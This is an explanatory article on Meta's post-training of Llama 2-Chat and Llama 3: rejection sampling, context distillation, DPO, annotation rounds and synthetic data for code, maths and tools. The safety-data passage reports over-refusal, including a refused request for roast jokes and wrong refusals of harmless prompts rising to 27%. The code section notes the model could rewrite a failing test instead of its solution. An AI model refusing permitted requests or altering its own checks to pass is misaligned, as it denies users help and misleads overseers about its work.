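Meta also trained Llama 2-Chat models with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters, though it held back the 34-billion model at release. It fine-tuned these models on answers selected by rejection sampling from the 70-billion-parameter model, rather than from their own answers. This is a form of distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one.

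In the bread example, the 7-billion-parameter model would have learned to reproduce, word by word, the short answer about starch that the reward model had picked from the largest model's drafts. No person wrote that answer, and quite possibly no person read it. The smaller model learned from human judgement indirectly, through a reward model that predicted people's choices and a larger model that wrote the answers.

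This meant Meta did not have to sample answers separately for every size of model, and it gave the smaller models better answers than they could have written themselves. But training a small model on answers containing facts outside its knowledge may teach it to state such things confidently whether or not it has the knowledge to support them. Touvron and colleagues had a similar concern about their reward models, which they built from versions of the chat model so that both would have the same knowledge, because a mismatch could favour made-up answers. They did not analyse whether distillation created a similar mismatch, and left its effects for future work.

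The smaller models performed well, but the available results don't show how much distillation contributed. In human evaluations, the 34-billion-parameter model won more than 75% of its comparisons with two open models of similar size, Vicuna-33B and Falcon 40B. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers to 67% of the questions, compared with 64% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Before post-training, it had scored about seven points lower than the larger model. The smaller models were also trained with PPO, using scores for their own answers, and Meta published no comparison with a small model trained on rejection-sampled answers of its own.

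### Answers written under a hidden instruction

The team also used the model itself to produce safer training answers. It placed an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a prompt designed to provoke an unsafe answer, which led the model to answer more safely. The team then removed the instruction and fine-tuned the model on the original prompt paired with the safer answer. This is called context distillation, because the model learns to behave as if the instruction were still there.

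The team generated many such instructions from templates, using adjectives like "responsible", "respectful" and "wise". Because annotators had labelled their prompts by type of risk, the team could also use more specific instructions. For a prompt about fraud, it instructed the model to deal with any immediate danger, decline the request, mention legal alternatives where possible, and encourage the user to rephrase the question. The model then worded the answer itself, using the prompt, label and outline that people had supplied. Answers written under these specific instructions got higher safety scores than those written under a general one.

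The method could also make a good answer worse. One user asked whether the Republican Party's symbol is an elephant because its members are "fat and lazy". Without the hidden instruction, the model's answer was no, and it traced the symbol to the cartoonist Thomas Nast. Adding the instruction produced an answer that criticized political stereotypes but never explained where the elephant came from.

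To limit such damage, the team used context distillation only on prompts meant to provoke the model. The safety reward model scored the original answer and the new one, and the team kept the new one only if it scored higher. This preserved the benefit on prompts that the model had handled badly, where answers had the most room to improve.

The veto was based only on safety, so it could favour a much less helpful answer. In another experiment, the team trained versions of the model on different amounts of safety data and asked each for jokes to use at a comedy roast. The version trained on a tenth of the data provided jokes, and its answer scored 0.18 for safety and 0.66 for helpfulness. The version trained on all of the data refused and offered general advice about humour, which scored 0.93 for safety and 0.38 for helpfulness. The refusal would have won easily if the two answers had been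 compared under the veto.

In the same experiment, adding safety data greatly improved safety scores while average helpfulness scores stayed level. Even with all the safety data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. The team also wrote 210 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", which is a sweet. The share of these that the model wrongly refused rose from 15% to 27% as the team added safety data. This increase barely affected the average helpfulness score, since few ordinary prompts contain dangerous-sounding words.

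After V3, the team used a related method, called Ghost Attention, to make Llama 2-Chat follow instructions throughout a conversation. Early RLHF versions would stop following an instruction, such as to act as Napoleon, after a few turns. The team added the instruction to every user message and had the latest model answer. It then deleted the instruction from all but the first message and trained the model on the final answer. Llama 2-Chat also supplied the lists of hobbies and public figures for the instructions. In a human evaluation, the model without this training could refer to its assigned hobby or character only 10% of the time by the fourth turn, and never by the sixth. With the training, it could always do so, up to the twentieth turn.

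### Did Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT?

Touvron and colleagues compared Llama 2-Chat with a March 2023 version of ChatGPT, using three kinds of judge.

| Judge | Prompts | Result for Llama 2-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's reward models | 584 for helpfulness, 1,586 for safety | preferred more than half the time on both, from V3 onwards |
| GPT-4 | the same sets | preferred more than 60% of the time, latest version |
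| Human raters | about 4,000 for helpfulness | 36% wins, 31.5% ties, 32.5% losses |
| Human raters, with no system prompt for ChatGPT | a repeat of the helpfulness evaluation | 44% wins |

Meta's reward models gave Llama 2-Chat its most favourable results, as expected, because the team had trained it, but not ChatGPT, to score well with them. GPT-4 was a more neutral judge, but it has its own biases, and on Meta's test comparisons its choices often differed from the annotators'.

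Part of the gap between GPT-4 and the human raters arises because Meta left ties out of GPT-4's results but not the human ones. Without ties, the human results give 36 wins for every 32.5 losses, a win rate of 52.6%, which is still well below GPT-4's figure. The prompts also differed, and GPT-4's results covered safety as well as helpfulness, while the human result in the table comes from the helpfulness evaluation. These differences make it impossible to say how much of the remaining gap reflects different preferences.

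The human result is probably the best guide to what people would prefer, but it is fragile. The raters agreed relatively little when the models were this close. Meta had also given ChatGPT the same system prompt as Llama 2-Chat, a standing instruction to be helpful, respectful and safe. When Meta removed it for ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat's share of wins rose by eight points, more than twice its original margin of wins over losses. On single-question prompts, its share rose from 36% to nearly 49%.

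The results also varied by subject. ChatGPT did better at helping with language, and Llama 2-Chat did better on factual questions, partly because of its style. The prompts included no programming tasks, where Llama 2 was weak. Touvron and colleagues conclude that the two models were about equal on this evaluation, and the human ratings support that conclusion better than a claim that either model won.

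## What did annotators contribute to Llama 3 over six rounds?

Meta released Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters in April 2024, then new versions of both in July, together with a flagship of 405 billion parameters. The newly pretrained models needed some answers to imitate before annotators could usefully compare the models' responses. Thomas Scialom told Latent Space that Meta's team could have collected demonstrations from annotators, as it had for Llama 2, but expected their answers to be worse than Llama 2's. The team had Llama 2 answer the prompts instead.

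Scialom concluded that the post-training of Llama 3 used "basically, almost" no human-written answers. Annotators mostly wrote prompts and judged the models' answers, though they also edited some of those answers, and Meta's annotation teams still wrote answers themselves for safety prompts.

### One round from start to finish

In each round, Meta gave its annotators several models at the same time. An annotator held a conversation of several turns and at each turn saw answers from two different models. The models could differ in training data or method, and one might be better at code, for example. The annotator chose an answer and graded the difference on four levels, much as for Llama 2. Meta later split each conversation by turn, so a four-turn conversation produced four comparisons, each with the earlier turns as context.

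The annotator could then edit the chosen answer, which gave the prompt three answers ranked in the order edited, chosen, rejected. Annotators could either change the text themselves or tell the model what was wrong and have it revise its own answer, so an "edited" answer may contain no words that a person wrote.

Scialom justified editing by saying that when both answers are bad, a corrected one shows the model a solution it wasn't finding by itself.

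Next, the team trained a reward model, starting from the pretrained language model. They used the same loss as for Llama 2 but dropped the margin term because it helped less as the data grew. They put each prompt in one sequence, followed by its two or three answers in random order, instead of processing each answer separately. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that this made training more efficient without reducing accuracy.

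Meta now used the annotators' grades as a filter, training only on comparisons marked "significantly better" or "better". During the Llama 2 project, close calls had become more common as the models improved. If the same happened with Llama 3, Meta paid for many judgements that it never used in training, although it doesn't say how many.

The team then used rejection sampling, as for Llama 2, to produce new training answers. A model generated typically 10 to 30 answers to each of the annotators' prompts, and the reward model selected the best. The model generating the answers was usually the strongest from the previous round, or the strongest at a particular skill. In later rounds, the team added system prompts specifying the tone, style or format of the answers. Using memory more efficiently made rejection sampling more than twice as fast.

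The team combined the selected answers with other data for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which took 8,500 to 9,000 training steps for the largest models. As with Llama 2, SFT started again from the pretrained model in each round. The team then trained the model directly on comparisons using direct preference optimization (DPO). At the reward model, SFT and DPO stages, it also averaged the parameters of models trained with different data or settings. The best resulting models wrote the answers for the next round of annotation.

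Meta went through this cycle six times. In his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert wrote in 2024 that he thought Meta used rounds largely for practical reasons. Vendors deliver comparisons in batches, and a series of smaller training runs lets a team check whether a project is on track before all the data has arrived. He also quoted a member of the Llama 3 team, who said the simple loop let people work separately on areas such as code and mathematics and feed their data into the same process.

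### How DPO learns from a comparison

The team had used PPO in the final stage of training Llama 2-Chat. They tried it again for Llama 3 but found that DPO took less computing power on large models and gave better results, especially on tests of following precise instructions.

DPO and PPO start from the same goal, which is to maximise an answer's score minus β times the model's divergence from where it started. *Direct Preference Optimization* uses the fact that this problem has an exact solution. The best possible model takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(score/β), and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Solving for the score gives:

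score = β ln(new probability / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Nobody can calculate the last term in practice, because it involves a sum over every possible answer. But a comparison depends only on the difference between two scores, and the term is the same for both answers, so it cancels out. The rest can replace the reward model's scores in the loss that Meta used for its reward models:

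loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(*C*)/π₀(*C*)] − β ln[π(*R*)/π₀(*R*)])

*C* is the chosen answer and *R* the rejected one. π(*C*) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the whole answer *C*, and π₀(*C*) is the probability from the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT. If π(*C*)/π₀(*C*) is above 1, DPO has made the answer more likely. As before, σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. A smaller β lets training move the model further from its starting point. Meta set β to 0.1 and the learning rate, which controls the size of each correction, to 10⁻⁵.

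At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both ratios are 1, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log probability of the starch explanation by 10 and lowers that of the dry-air story by 10. The gap is 20, β reduces it to 2, σ(2) is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. A change of 10 in log probability multiplies or divides the probability of an answer by about 22,000. Spread over 284 tokens, the average length of the answers in Meta's comparisons, that is only about 3.5% per token.

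Corrections are larger when the model ranks a pair in the wrong order and shrink as the gap grows in the right direction. In the example, the weight on each correction falls from 0.5 to 0.12. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports experiments in which a version without this weighting could make a model's writing degenerate.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so it can improve even when the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, saw this when they trained Llama 2-Chat on school maths problems, using pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. They added the ordinary SFT loss on the correct solution, which directly makes it more likely. After one round, the model solved 73.1% of the test problems, compared with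 61.8% after plain DPO and 55.6% before training. SFT on the correct solutions alone reached 65.2%, but it also made the incorrect solutions more likely.

Meta added the same term for Llama 3, with a weight of 0.2 instead of the 1 that Pang and colleagues had used. Meta says this made training more stable and preserved the format of answers, but gives no figures. The maths result is a strong reason to try the term, though it comes from problems with a known answer, not from annotators' preferences. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the combined loss worked better than plain DPO for training a model to take several people's points of view into account.

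Meta's other modification was to leave formatting tokens, which mark where a message begins and ends, out of the DPO loss. These tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected answer, so the loss would otherwise push their probability up and down at the same time. The team suspected that this conflict had caused some models to repeat themselves at the end of an answer or stop abruptly.

The way DPO works also helps explain why an edited answer is worth paying for. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that improving the chosen answers while keeping the rejected ones fixed consistently gave better models. Varying the rejected answers while keeping the chosen ones fixed changed little. They argue that DPO can't be expected to produce answers much better than the chosen ones in its data. If both answers are bad, even the better one is therefore a low target,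 and editing it raises the target. Meta describes the three-way ranking as part of reward-model training and doesn't say exactly how it used edited answers in DPO, so the size of this benefit for Llama 3 is unknown.

### Why DPO used mainly the latest comparisons

Meta trained the reward model on all the usable comparisons collected so far, but used mainly the most recent batches for DPO. Meta says it favored recent batches because their answers are closer to what the model in training would write. DPO changes the probability of particular answers, so making a clumsy answer less likely helps little once the model has stopped writing that way. An old comparison of two clumsy answers can still be useful for training a reward model, because the annotator's choice shows what they valued.

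The match was only approximate, since models from earlier rounds had written the answers. Later experiments suggest that even an approximate match helps, but that this depends on the model. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's finished 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with DPO, either on its own fresh answers or on an existing set written by other models. The fresh answers raised its win rate on a standard chat benchmark by 9.5 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for the existing set.

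Zephyr, a less thoroughly trained model, gained 5.6 points from its own answers and 12.7 from the existing set. After that first round on the existing set, it gained 12.5 points from its own answers and 3.0 from the existing set. Phi-2, a smaller model, got slightly worse when it trained on its own answers. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied examples of good and bad answers, and only later benefits most from comparisons of its own answers. This fits Meta's order of work, in which Llama 3 went through SFT before DPO. But another model labelled the pairs in these experiments, so the experiments don't show how fast human comparisons go out of date.

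Meta's practice of taking the two answers from different models also has some support. *AIR* (2025) found that pairing an answer from the model in training with one from an outside model beat pairing two of its own answers by 2.6 points and two outside answers by 1.4. Using only outside answers can lose much of the potential gain. In *CroCo* (2026), a multilingual model trained on comparisons of another model's answers improved by at most 1.7 points, and often not at all. Meta's annotation models were mostly related to one another, so their answers probably differed less than those in either experiment.

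### What the comparisons and the fine-tuning data covered

Meta published the make-up of both datasets as percentages, without saying how many examples they contained.

| Type of data | Share of comparisons | Average turns | Share of SFT examples | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 82.0% | 4.1 | 52.7% | 6.3 |
| Code | 6.9% | 3.2 | 14.9% | 2.7 |
| Other languages | 5.2% | 1.8 | 3.0% | 2.7 |
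| Reasoning and tools | 5.9% | 1.6 | 21.2% | 3.1 |
| Exam-like questions | not listed | – | 8.1% | 2.3 |
| Long documents | not listed | – | 0.1% | 6.7 |

Most of the annotators' comparisons covered general English, which includes factual questions and requests with precise instructions. General English made up only about half of the SFT data, and the share for reasoning and tools was more than three times as large as in the comparisons. Much of the difference probably comes from synthetic data Meta produced for specific skills.

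The percentages only roughly reflect what the model was trained on, because Meta repeated some high-quality sources several times during training and used only part of others. Examples also differ in length. Long documents account for about one SFT example in 900 but roughly 5% of tokens, because each example averages 38,000 tokens. The SFT figures also leave out safety data, for which Meta relied mainly on people.

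*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists three main sources for the SFT data: annotators' prompts with answers chosen by rejection sampling, synthetic data for particular skills, and "small amounts of human-curated data". The largest human contribution was therefore the prompts, which models then answered.

Meta doesn't break down the whole dataset by source, but it does for the data in languages other than English. Human annotations, mostly open-ended prompts, made up 2.4% of that data. Answers that models wrote to annotators' prompts made up 18.8%, and the rest came from existing language datasets and translated reasoning problems.

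Working from the Llama 2 figures and rumours, Lambert estimated in Interconnects that Meta had probably spent at least $10 million to $20 million on preference data for the final model. He also wrote that preference data was now the only human data in this kind of training. That overstates the case for Llama 3, because annotators also edited responses and wrote safety answers by hand.

### How the annotators' task changed

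As Llama 3 improved, easy prompts revealed less about its weaknesses, so after each round Meta asked for more complex ones in the areas where the model lagged. It also analysed the quality of the comparisons, ran human evaluations and gave annotators specific feedback. Answers in the comparisons averaged 284 tokens, up from 234 for Llama 2, which Meta takes as a sign that the tasks had become more complex.

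Much of what annotators worked on next thus depended on where the model had failed. In the last round, they were probably writing prompts that few ordinary users would have typed. Such prompts are useful for finding faults, but they made the collected prompts less representative of everyday use.

Some annotators also wrote system prompts that set a role, a length or a format, as a business building a product on Llama 3 might. Meta calls a model's ability to keep to such instructions throughout a conversation steerability. The annotators then talked with the models and judged how consistently they followed the prompts.

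Meta prints one example, for an assistant that plans meals for a family of two adults, three teenagers and two preschoolers. It has to plan two or three days at a time, assume three if the user doesn't say, and use leftovers on the second day. It should write a shopping list only after the family approves the plan. If the user lacks inspiration, it should ask where they would like to go on holiday and suggest dishes from there.

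A model can fail to follow an instruction this long in many ways, and some of these failures arise only after several turns. For example, someone has to notice if the model gives the shopping list before the family has approved the plan. For Llama 2, the team had dealt with forgotten instructions through Ghost Attention, which used largely model-generated instructions and answers. For Llama 3, people invented the situations and compared the responses. Meta then used these comparisons for the reward model, rejection sampling, SFT and DPO.

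### How Meta filtered the models' answers

Most of the SFT data came from models, and Meta found that it needed careful cleaning. In early rounds, the answers contained too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies. The team wrote rules to remove or change such examples. It adjusted how often phrases like "I'm sorry" appeared rather than deleting them all.

Models did most of the remaining filtering. The team fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to sort examples by topic, from broad areas such as mathematical reasoning down to narrower ones such as geometry. The team then counted an example as good if its reward-model score was in the top quarter or if Llama 3 gave it full marks. Llama 3 rated general English examples on accuracy, instruction following, and tone and presentation. For code, it looked for bugs and checked whether the answer did what the user wanted.

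The two measures often disagreed, and Meta kept every example that either of them rated as good. On an internal test, this combination had the best recall, meaning that it found the largest share of the good examples. Accepting an example on either measure can only raise recall, but it also lets in more bad examples, because it includes the mistakes of both. If each measure passed a quarter of the data and the two were unrelated, together they would pass 44%. Meta does not report how many of the accepted examples were actually good.

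The team also wanted to favour difficult examples. They used Llama 3 70B to label the separate intentions in each prompt, assuming that prompts with more intentions are more complex. The question about stale bread has one intention, while a request to explain it to a child, compare bread with cake and put the result in a table has several. They also used Llama 3 to rate the difficulty of whole conversations on a three-point scale.

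Finally, the team removed near-duplicates. They used RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, to group similar conversations. They ranked the conversations in each group by quality multiplied by difficulty, then worked down from the top, keeping only those that were different enough from the ones already kept. Out of forty similar conversations about stale bread, perhaps two or three would remain.

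Earlier versions of Llama 3 judged whether code answers were correct and well written, and at first the team kept only answers that passed on both counts. Benchmark results got worse because this filter mostly removed difficult prompts, which models were less likely to answer well. The team then revised answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed.

### Which decisions people made

| Decision | Made by |
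|---|---|
| What to ask | annotators, with Meta's team setting topics and difficulty |
| What the candidate answers were | models |
| Which of two answers was better | annotators |
| How to improve the chosen answer | annotators, sometimes with a model rewriting it |
| Which of 10 to 30 new answers to keep | the reward model |
| Which phrases were overused | Meta's team |
| Whether an example was good enough | the reward model or Llama 3 |
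| How difficult an example was | Llama 3 |
| How much of each kind of data to use | Meta's team, guided by benchmark results |

Annotators had the most influence at the start of a round. After that, their judgements affected training mainly through the reward model, which first chose an answer and then helped decide whether the example was good enough to keep. If the reward model scored confident but wrong explanations too highly, the same error could get one selected in rejection sampling and then past the quality filter. Llama 3's own rating could not prevent this, because a high score from either model was enough to pass.

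Annotators also evaluated the model at the end. Meta collected about 7,000 prompts, roughly 60% of them hard, and hid them from the teams training Llama 3. Annotators compared its answers with those of competing models on a seven-point scale, and Meta counted a win only when they rated one answer "better" or "much better". The 405-billion-parameter model performed about as well as a January 2024 version of GPT-4. It was ahead on multi-turn reasoning and coding but behind in Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese. Results against the newer GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were mixed. Meta found that tone, structure and length strongly affected these judgements, and it was training Llama 3 to do well on them.

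## Which Llama 3 skills came from model-written data, and which still needed people?

Thomas Scialom told Latent Space that Meta had collected no annotations for code, reasoning or languages other than English when it trained Llama 2. For Llama 3, the team needed training data for all of these, and for using tools and reading long documents. In *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), Meta said that the "vast majority" of the SFT examples were synthetic. In *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), published the same day, it said only "the majority". Neither gives a number, and the synthetic share differed greatly between skills.

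| Skill | Prompts from | Answers from | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | mostly models, starting from existing code | models | parsers, tests and Llama 3 |
| Mathematics | existing text, and people where the model was weak | models | known answers, running code, reward models |
| Long documents | models | models, or an existing code file | no check reported |
| Other languages | people, existing datasets, translation | models and existing datasets | language checks, the reward model |
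| Tool use | models at first, then people | models, with people's edits | people |
| Safety | mainly people | mainly people | Meta's reviewers, with AI-assisted tools |

Lambert writes that models of Llama 2's generation were not reliable enough to generate training data or supervise its production, but that models as capable as GPT-4 were. Llama 3 was about that capable, but Meta still trusted its output more in some subjects than in others.

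### How Llama 3 wrote and tested code

*Code Llama* (2023) describes a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained further on code. The paper says Meta replaced human feedback with the results of running programs because only professional developers can write or judge good programming data, which makes it expensive. Meta had the 7-billion-parameter model write unit tests and ten Python solutions to each problem. With the same amount of compute, this worked better than having the 34-billion-parameter model write fewer solutions.

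For Llama 3, Meta generated more than 2.7 million synthetic code examples, almost a hundred for every demonstration that annotators had written for Llama 2. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how the team made about a million of them:

1. Show Llama 3 a random piece of existing code and have it write a programming problem inspired by that code. This produces a wide range of problems, including unusual ones.
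2. Have Llama 3 solve the problem in a given language. Solutions were better when the prompt included general rules of good programming and required the model to explain its thinking in comments.
3. Inspect the solution with a parser and a linter, programs that find faults in code without running it. They catch syntax errors, missing imports and variables that have no value yet.
4. Have Llama 3 write unit tests, then run them on the solution in an isolated environment. This catches crashes and some errors of logic.
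5. If a check fails, give Llama 3 the problem, the faulty solution and the error messages, and have it try again.
6. Use the conversation for SFT only if the final version passes every check.

About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after the model corrected them. If Meta had discarded every failed first attempt, it would have lost these examples, and probably many of the harder problems with them.

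A solution can pass its tests and still be wrong, because Llama 3 wrote the tests too. For example, if the model writes code to identify leap years but leaves out the rule that most century years are not leap years, the code will wrongly accept 1900, and the model's tests may expect that result. After a failed test, the model could also change the test instead of the solution. Meta acknowledges that the procedure only approximates a check for correctness.

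### Why the largest model could not learn from its own raw output

Meta's 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models improved significantly when they trained on data from a larger, more capable model. The 405-billion-parameter model had no larger Llama to learn from, and in early experiments, training it on its own output did not help and could make it worse. Meta then added the checks and error messages, which it calls "a source of truth". Meta gives no figures for these experiments and explains the result only briefly, but a simplified case shows why it makes sense.

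Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 60 of 100 attempts. If it trains on all 100, it sees right and wrong solutions in the same proportions in which it already writes them, so nothing in the training favours the right ones. On average, the corrections cancel out. Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the model writes solution *y*, and let ∇ stand for the change in the parameters that raises a quantity fastest. Training on *y* pushes the parameters in the direction ∇ln *p*(*y*), which equals ∇*p*(*y*)/*p*(*y*). Weighting each push by how often the model writes that solution gives:

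average push = Σ *p*(*y*) × ∇*p*(*y*)/*p*(*y*) = ∇Σ *p*(*y*) = ∇1 = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. A real sample is finite, so chance imbalances in it still change the model a little, and not necessarily for the better. Since each round of SFT restarted from the pretrained model, a new model that learned only from its predecessor's unfiltered solutions would copy the predecessor, including its mistakes, and perhaps imperfectly.

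If the tests pass 95% of the right solutions and 10% of the wrong ones, 57 right and 4 wrong solutions remain from the 100 attempts, so 93% of the training examples are correct instead of 60%. Training on these filtered examples makes right solutions more likely, because running the code adds information: it can reveal mistakes that the model did not detect. A smaller model that solves only 40 problems in 100 could gain even from the unfiltered solutions, since 60% of those are right.

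Scialom made a similar argument on Latent Space, though about future models rather than Llama 3. He said a model can learn something that was not already in its weights if it checks its work with a calculator, a search engine or a code interpreter and then trains on the result.

Despite this finding, a model can learn from its own answers. Llama 3 did so in every round of rejection sampling, but a reward model trained on people's choices selected which answers to keep.

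### Code that tests could not judge

Llama 3 was better at common programming languages, such as Python and C++, than at less common ones, such as TypeScript and PHP, for which Meta had less training data. The team had the model translate programs from the common languages into the others and kept translations that passed checks for syntax, compilation and execution. Meta reports a significant improvement on MultiPL-E, a benchmark covering many programming languages, but does not say how large it was. In *Scaling LLMs with Synthetic Data Loops*, a talk on Llama 3's post-training, Gururangan (2024) listed adapting to rare kinds of data as one use of such techniques.

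Running a program does little to show whether an explanation of it is good, so Meta used backtranslation for explanations, documentation and some debugging. This produced about 1.2 million conversations. Llama 3 explained a piece of code from the pretraining data, tried to rebuild the code from the explanation alone, then compared the result with the original and scored it. Meta trained on the highest-scoring examples.

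The method checks whether an explanation is complete more than whether it is clear. If an explanation leaves out that a function sorts a list in descending order, the rebuilt code will probably sort it the wrong way, and the score should fall. But an explanation that tediously restates every line of code would score very well, even though it would be of little use to a reader.

Both procedures began with existing code, much of it presumably written by programmers who had no part in training Llama 3. Meta also trained a code expert model to give its paid annotators better answers to compare and edit. It made this model by continuing to train a partly pretrained copy of Llama 3 on a trillion tokens, more than 85% of them code. Meta also used the expert to generate candidate answers for rejection sampling on annotators' coding prompts.

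These answers were harder to test because they often mixed code with prose, and some prompts required only pseudo-code or a small change to a longer program. Meta therefore had Llama 3 judge them and used system prompts to get better code. In one example, Llama 3 wrote a function that counts the ways to climb a staircase. With the system prompt, it added comments and saved memory by storing only the last two results instead of one for every step.

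### Mathematics: right answers and wrong reasoning

Good mathematics problems are scarce, especially hard ones. To get more, Meta converted mathematical text from its pretraining data into questions and answers. It also drew up a taxonomy of mathematical skills, found the ones Llama 3 was bad at, and asked people to write problems that required them. Llama 3 wrote the solutions, which would have been much more work for people than writing the problems.

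Llama 3 wrote several step-by-step solutions to a problem, and Meta kept those that reached the correct answer. Meta also had Llama 3 check whether the steps were valid, since a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning or luck. In its work on images, Meta found that this happened more often with questions the model usually got wrong.

When a model rarely answers a question correctly, its correct answers are more likely to be lucky guesses. If it reasons soundly in 80 of 100 attempts at a four-option multiple-choice question and guesses in the other 20, it will get about 85 right, and 94% of those will be based on sound reasoning. If it reasons soundly in only 5 attempts and guesses in 95, it will still get about 29 right, but only 17% of those will be based on sound reasoning. For the image data, Meta dropped questions on which too few attempts succeeded. This improves the reasoning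 in the training data but also removes difficult questions.

For math, Meta trained reward models to judge final answers and individual steps, and used them to remove solutions with faulty reasoning. On harder problems, the step scores also guided a search through possible solutions that favored promising partial ones. In other examples, Llama 3 combined its reasoning with Python code, and Meta ran the code to find invalid steps. Meta also had Llama 3 correct some of its own wrong solutions, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes as a way to "simulate human feedback".

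Meta does not say how many mathematics problems people wrote, or whether people or models labelled the reasoning steps used to train its reward models. The human share of this data is therefore unclear, though people were clearly still useful for coming up with new questions.

### Long documents: too much for annotators to read

Llama 3 learned to handle up to 128,000 tokens at the end of pretraining, but lost much of this ability when Meta then fine-tuned it only on short examples. Adding long examples could have helped, but Meta considered it largely impractical to have people produce them. An average one was very roughly 28,000 words of English, which an annotator would need about two hours just to read.

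Meta had an earlier version of Llama 3 write about short passages, then trained Llama 3 on whole documents. The earlier version wrote a question and answer about an 8,000-token section of a document. In training, Llama 3 received the full document with the question, so it also had to find the relevant passage. For summaries, the earlier version summarised each section and then summarised the summaries. Meta paired the result with the full document and also used the summaries to generate questions about the document as a whole.

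For code, the team removed a file that at least five other files in a project depended on. The model had to work out which files needed it and write the missing code. Here the original file provided a reliable answer.

The questions and summaries had no such guarantee, and Meta does not mention a way of checking them. An answer based on one section could be wrong if a later section corrected it, and a detail missing from a section's summary would probably also be missing from the final one. The data still helped, and Meta got the best combined results on short and long tasks when long examples made up just 0.1% of the mix. DPO needed no long examples, as long as the model was already good at long documents after SFT. Meta suspects this is because DPO involves fewer training steps.

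Meta used its pretraining text in a similar way to teach Llama 3 to decline questions it couldn't answer correctly. Llama 3 wrote a factual question about a passage, answered it several times, and marked the answers against the passage. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, it wrote a refusal to be used as training data. This works only if the passage is correct, so Meta collected a limited amount of labelled data for sensitive topics on which false or contradictory claims are common.

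### Other languages: what the 2.4% leaves out

Llama 3's multilingual training focused on German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai. Meta published the sources of its SFT data for these languages:

| Source | Share | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotations | 2.4% | mostly open-ended prompts, from linguists and native speakers |
| Rejection-sampled data | 18.8% | the prompts, and the comparisons behind the reward model |
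| Translated reasoning data | 34.6% | little directly, since the problems were synthetic |
| Data from other language tasks | 44.2% | exam questions and texts that existed already |

Human annotations made up 2.4% of the multilingual data, which was itself about 3% of all SFT examples, so they came to only about 7 in every 10,000 examples. But people contributed to much more of the multilingual data than these annotations, so it would be wrong to call the other 97.6% "synthetic". The largest share came from existing material, such as exams and texts available in two languages, which Meta turned into conversations. Little of this was new work by Meta's annotators.

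Meta generally avoided machine-translated training data because it can sound unnatural and carry over biases about names, gender and culture. Meta also did not want to train the model only on tasks rooted in English-speaking culture. It made an exception for mathematical reasoning, because the language is simple and Meta found few quality problems in the translations. The translated examples brought strong gains on MGSM, a test of school mathematics in several languages.

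In rejection sampling, high temperatures made answers more creative, but the answers sometimes switched to another language, so Meta settled on a moderate temperature of 0.6 for the final round. Meta also checked that answers matched the language and script of the prompt before the reward model chose among them. For example, if someone writes Hindi in the Latin alphabet, the answer shouldn't be in Devanagari, the script normally used for Hindi.

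As with code, Meta trained a multilingual expert model to make the annotators' work more useful. Meta branched it off from the main pretraining run and continued training it on data that was 90% multilingual. Annotators worked with this expert until the main model finished pretraining. They still had to judge the answers, but the expert gave them better ones to compare. For example, an annotator choosing between two fluent Hindi answers can pick the more helpful one, rather than mainly the less clumsy one.

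Scialom told Latent Space that the ability to work in several languages had emerged almost naturally from very little data. This may help explain why Meta thought 3% was enough, though Llama 3 still trailed GPT-4 in some languages.

### Tool use: people judged every step

Meta trained Llama 3 to use a search engine, a Python interpreter and Wolfram Alpha, a service that answers mathematical and scientific questions. Meta relied more on people to teach tool use than to teach coding, even though a computer can run both tool calls and programs.

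Training in tool use began with synthetic data. Llama 3 wrote prompts that required a tool, such as questions about events after its training data ended, then called the tool and answered. Meta removed about 30% of these examples because the calls didn't run or had formatting problems. The model learned the basics from this early training, so annotators had less to correct later.

Annotators then worked through conversations one message at a time, choosing the better of two possible next messages, such as two search queries. If both had major problems, they edited one. The chosen or edited message became part of the conversation, the tool returned its result, and the annotator went on to the next pair. Annotators could not change the tool's results. The tasks gradually grew from single requests to longer conversations, analysis of uploaded files, and problems with more than three steps or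 an unhelpful search result.

Judging each message separately makes sense because errors accumulate. If a task takes five messages and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will complete 59% of tasks without an error. Comparing two whole conversations would show which turned out better, but not which message caused the problem. Annotators also replaced a bad message before continuing, which kept the mistake from affecting the rest of the example.

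For tool use, rejection sampling did not replace people, although it supplied much of Llama 3's other training data. Meta dropped it for this skill because it did not improve benchmark results. Meta does not explain why it failed to help, but few of the annotators' comparisons involved tools, so perhaps the reward model had not learned to recognise a good tool call.

Models wrote more of the training data for function calling, in which a developer describes a new tool and the model has to use it correctly. Meta collected real functions and calls from public code, and Llama 3 wrote a request to match each call, so every request already had a correct answer. Several copies of Llama 3 in different roles also generated longer conversations with invented tools.

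### Safety: people wrote the answers, and often disagreed

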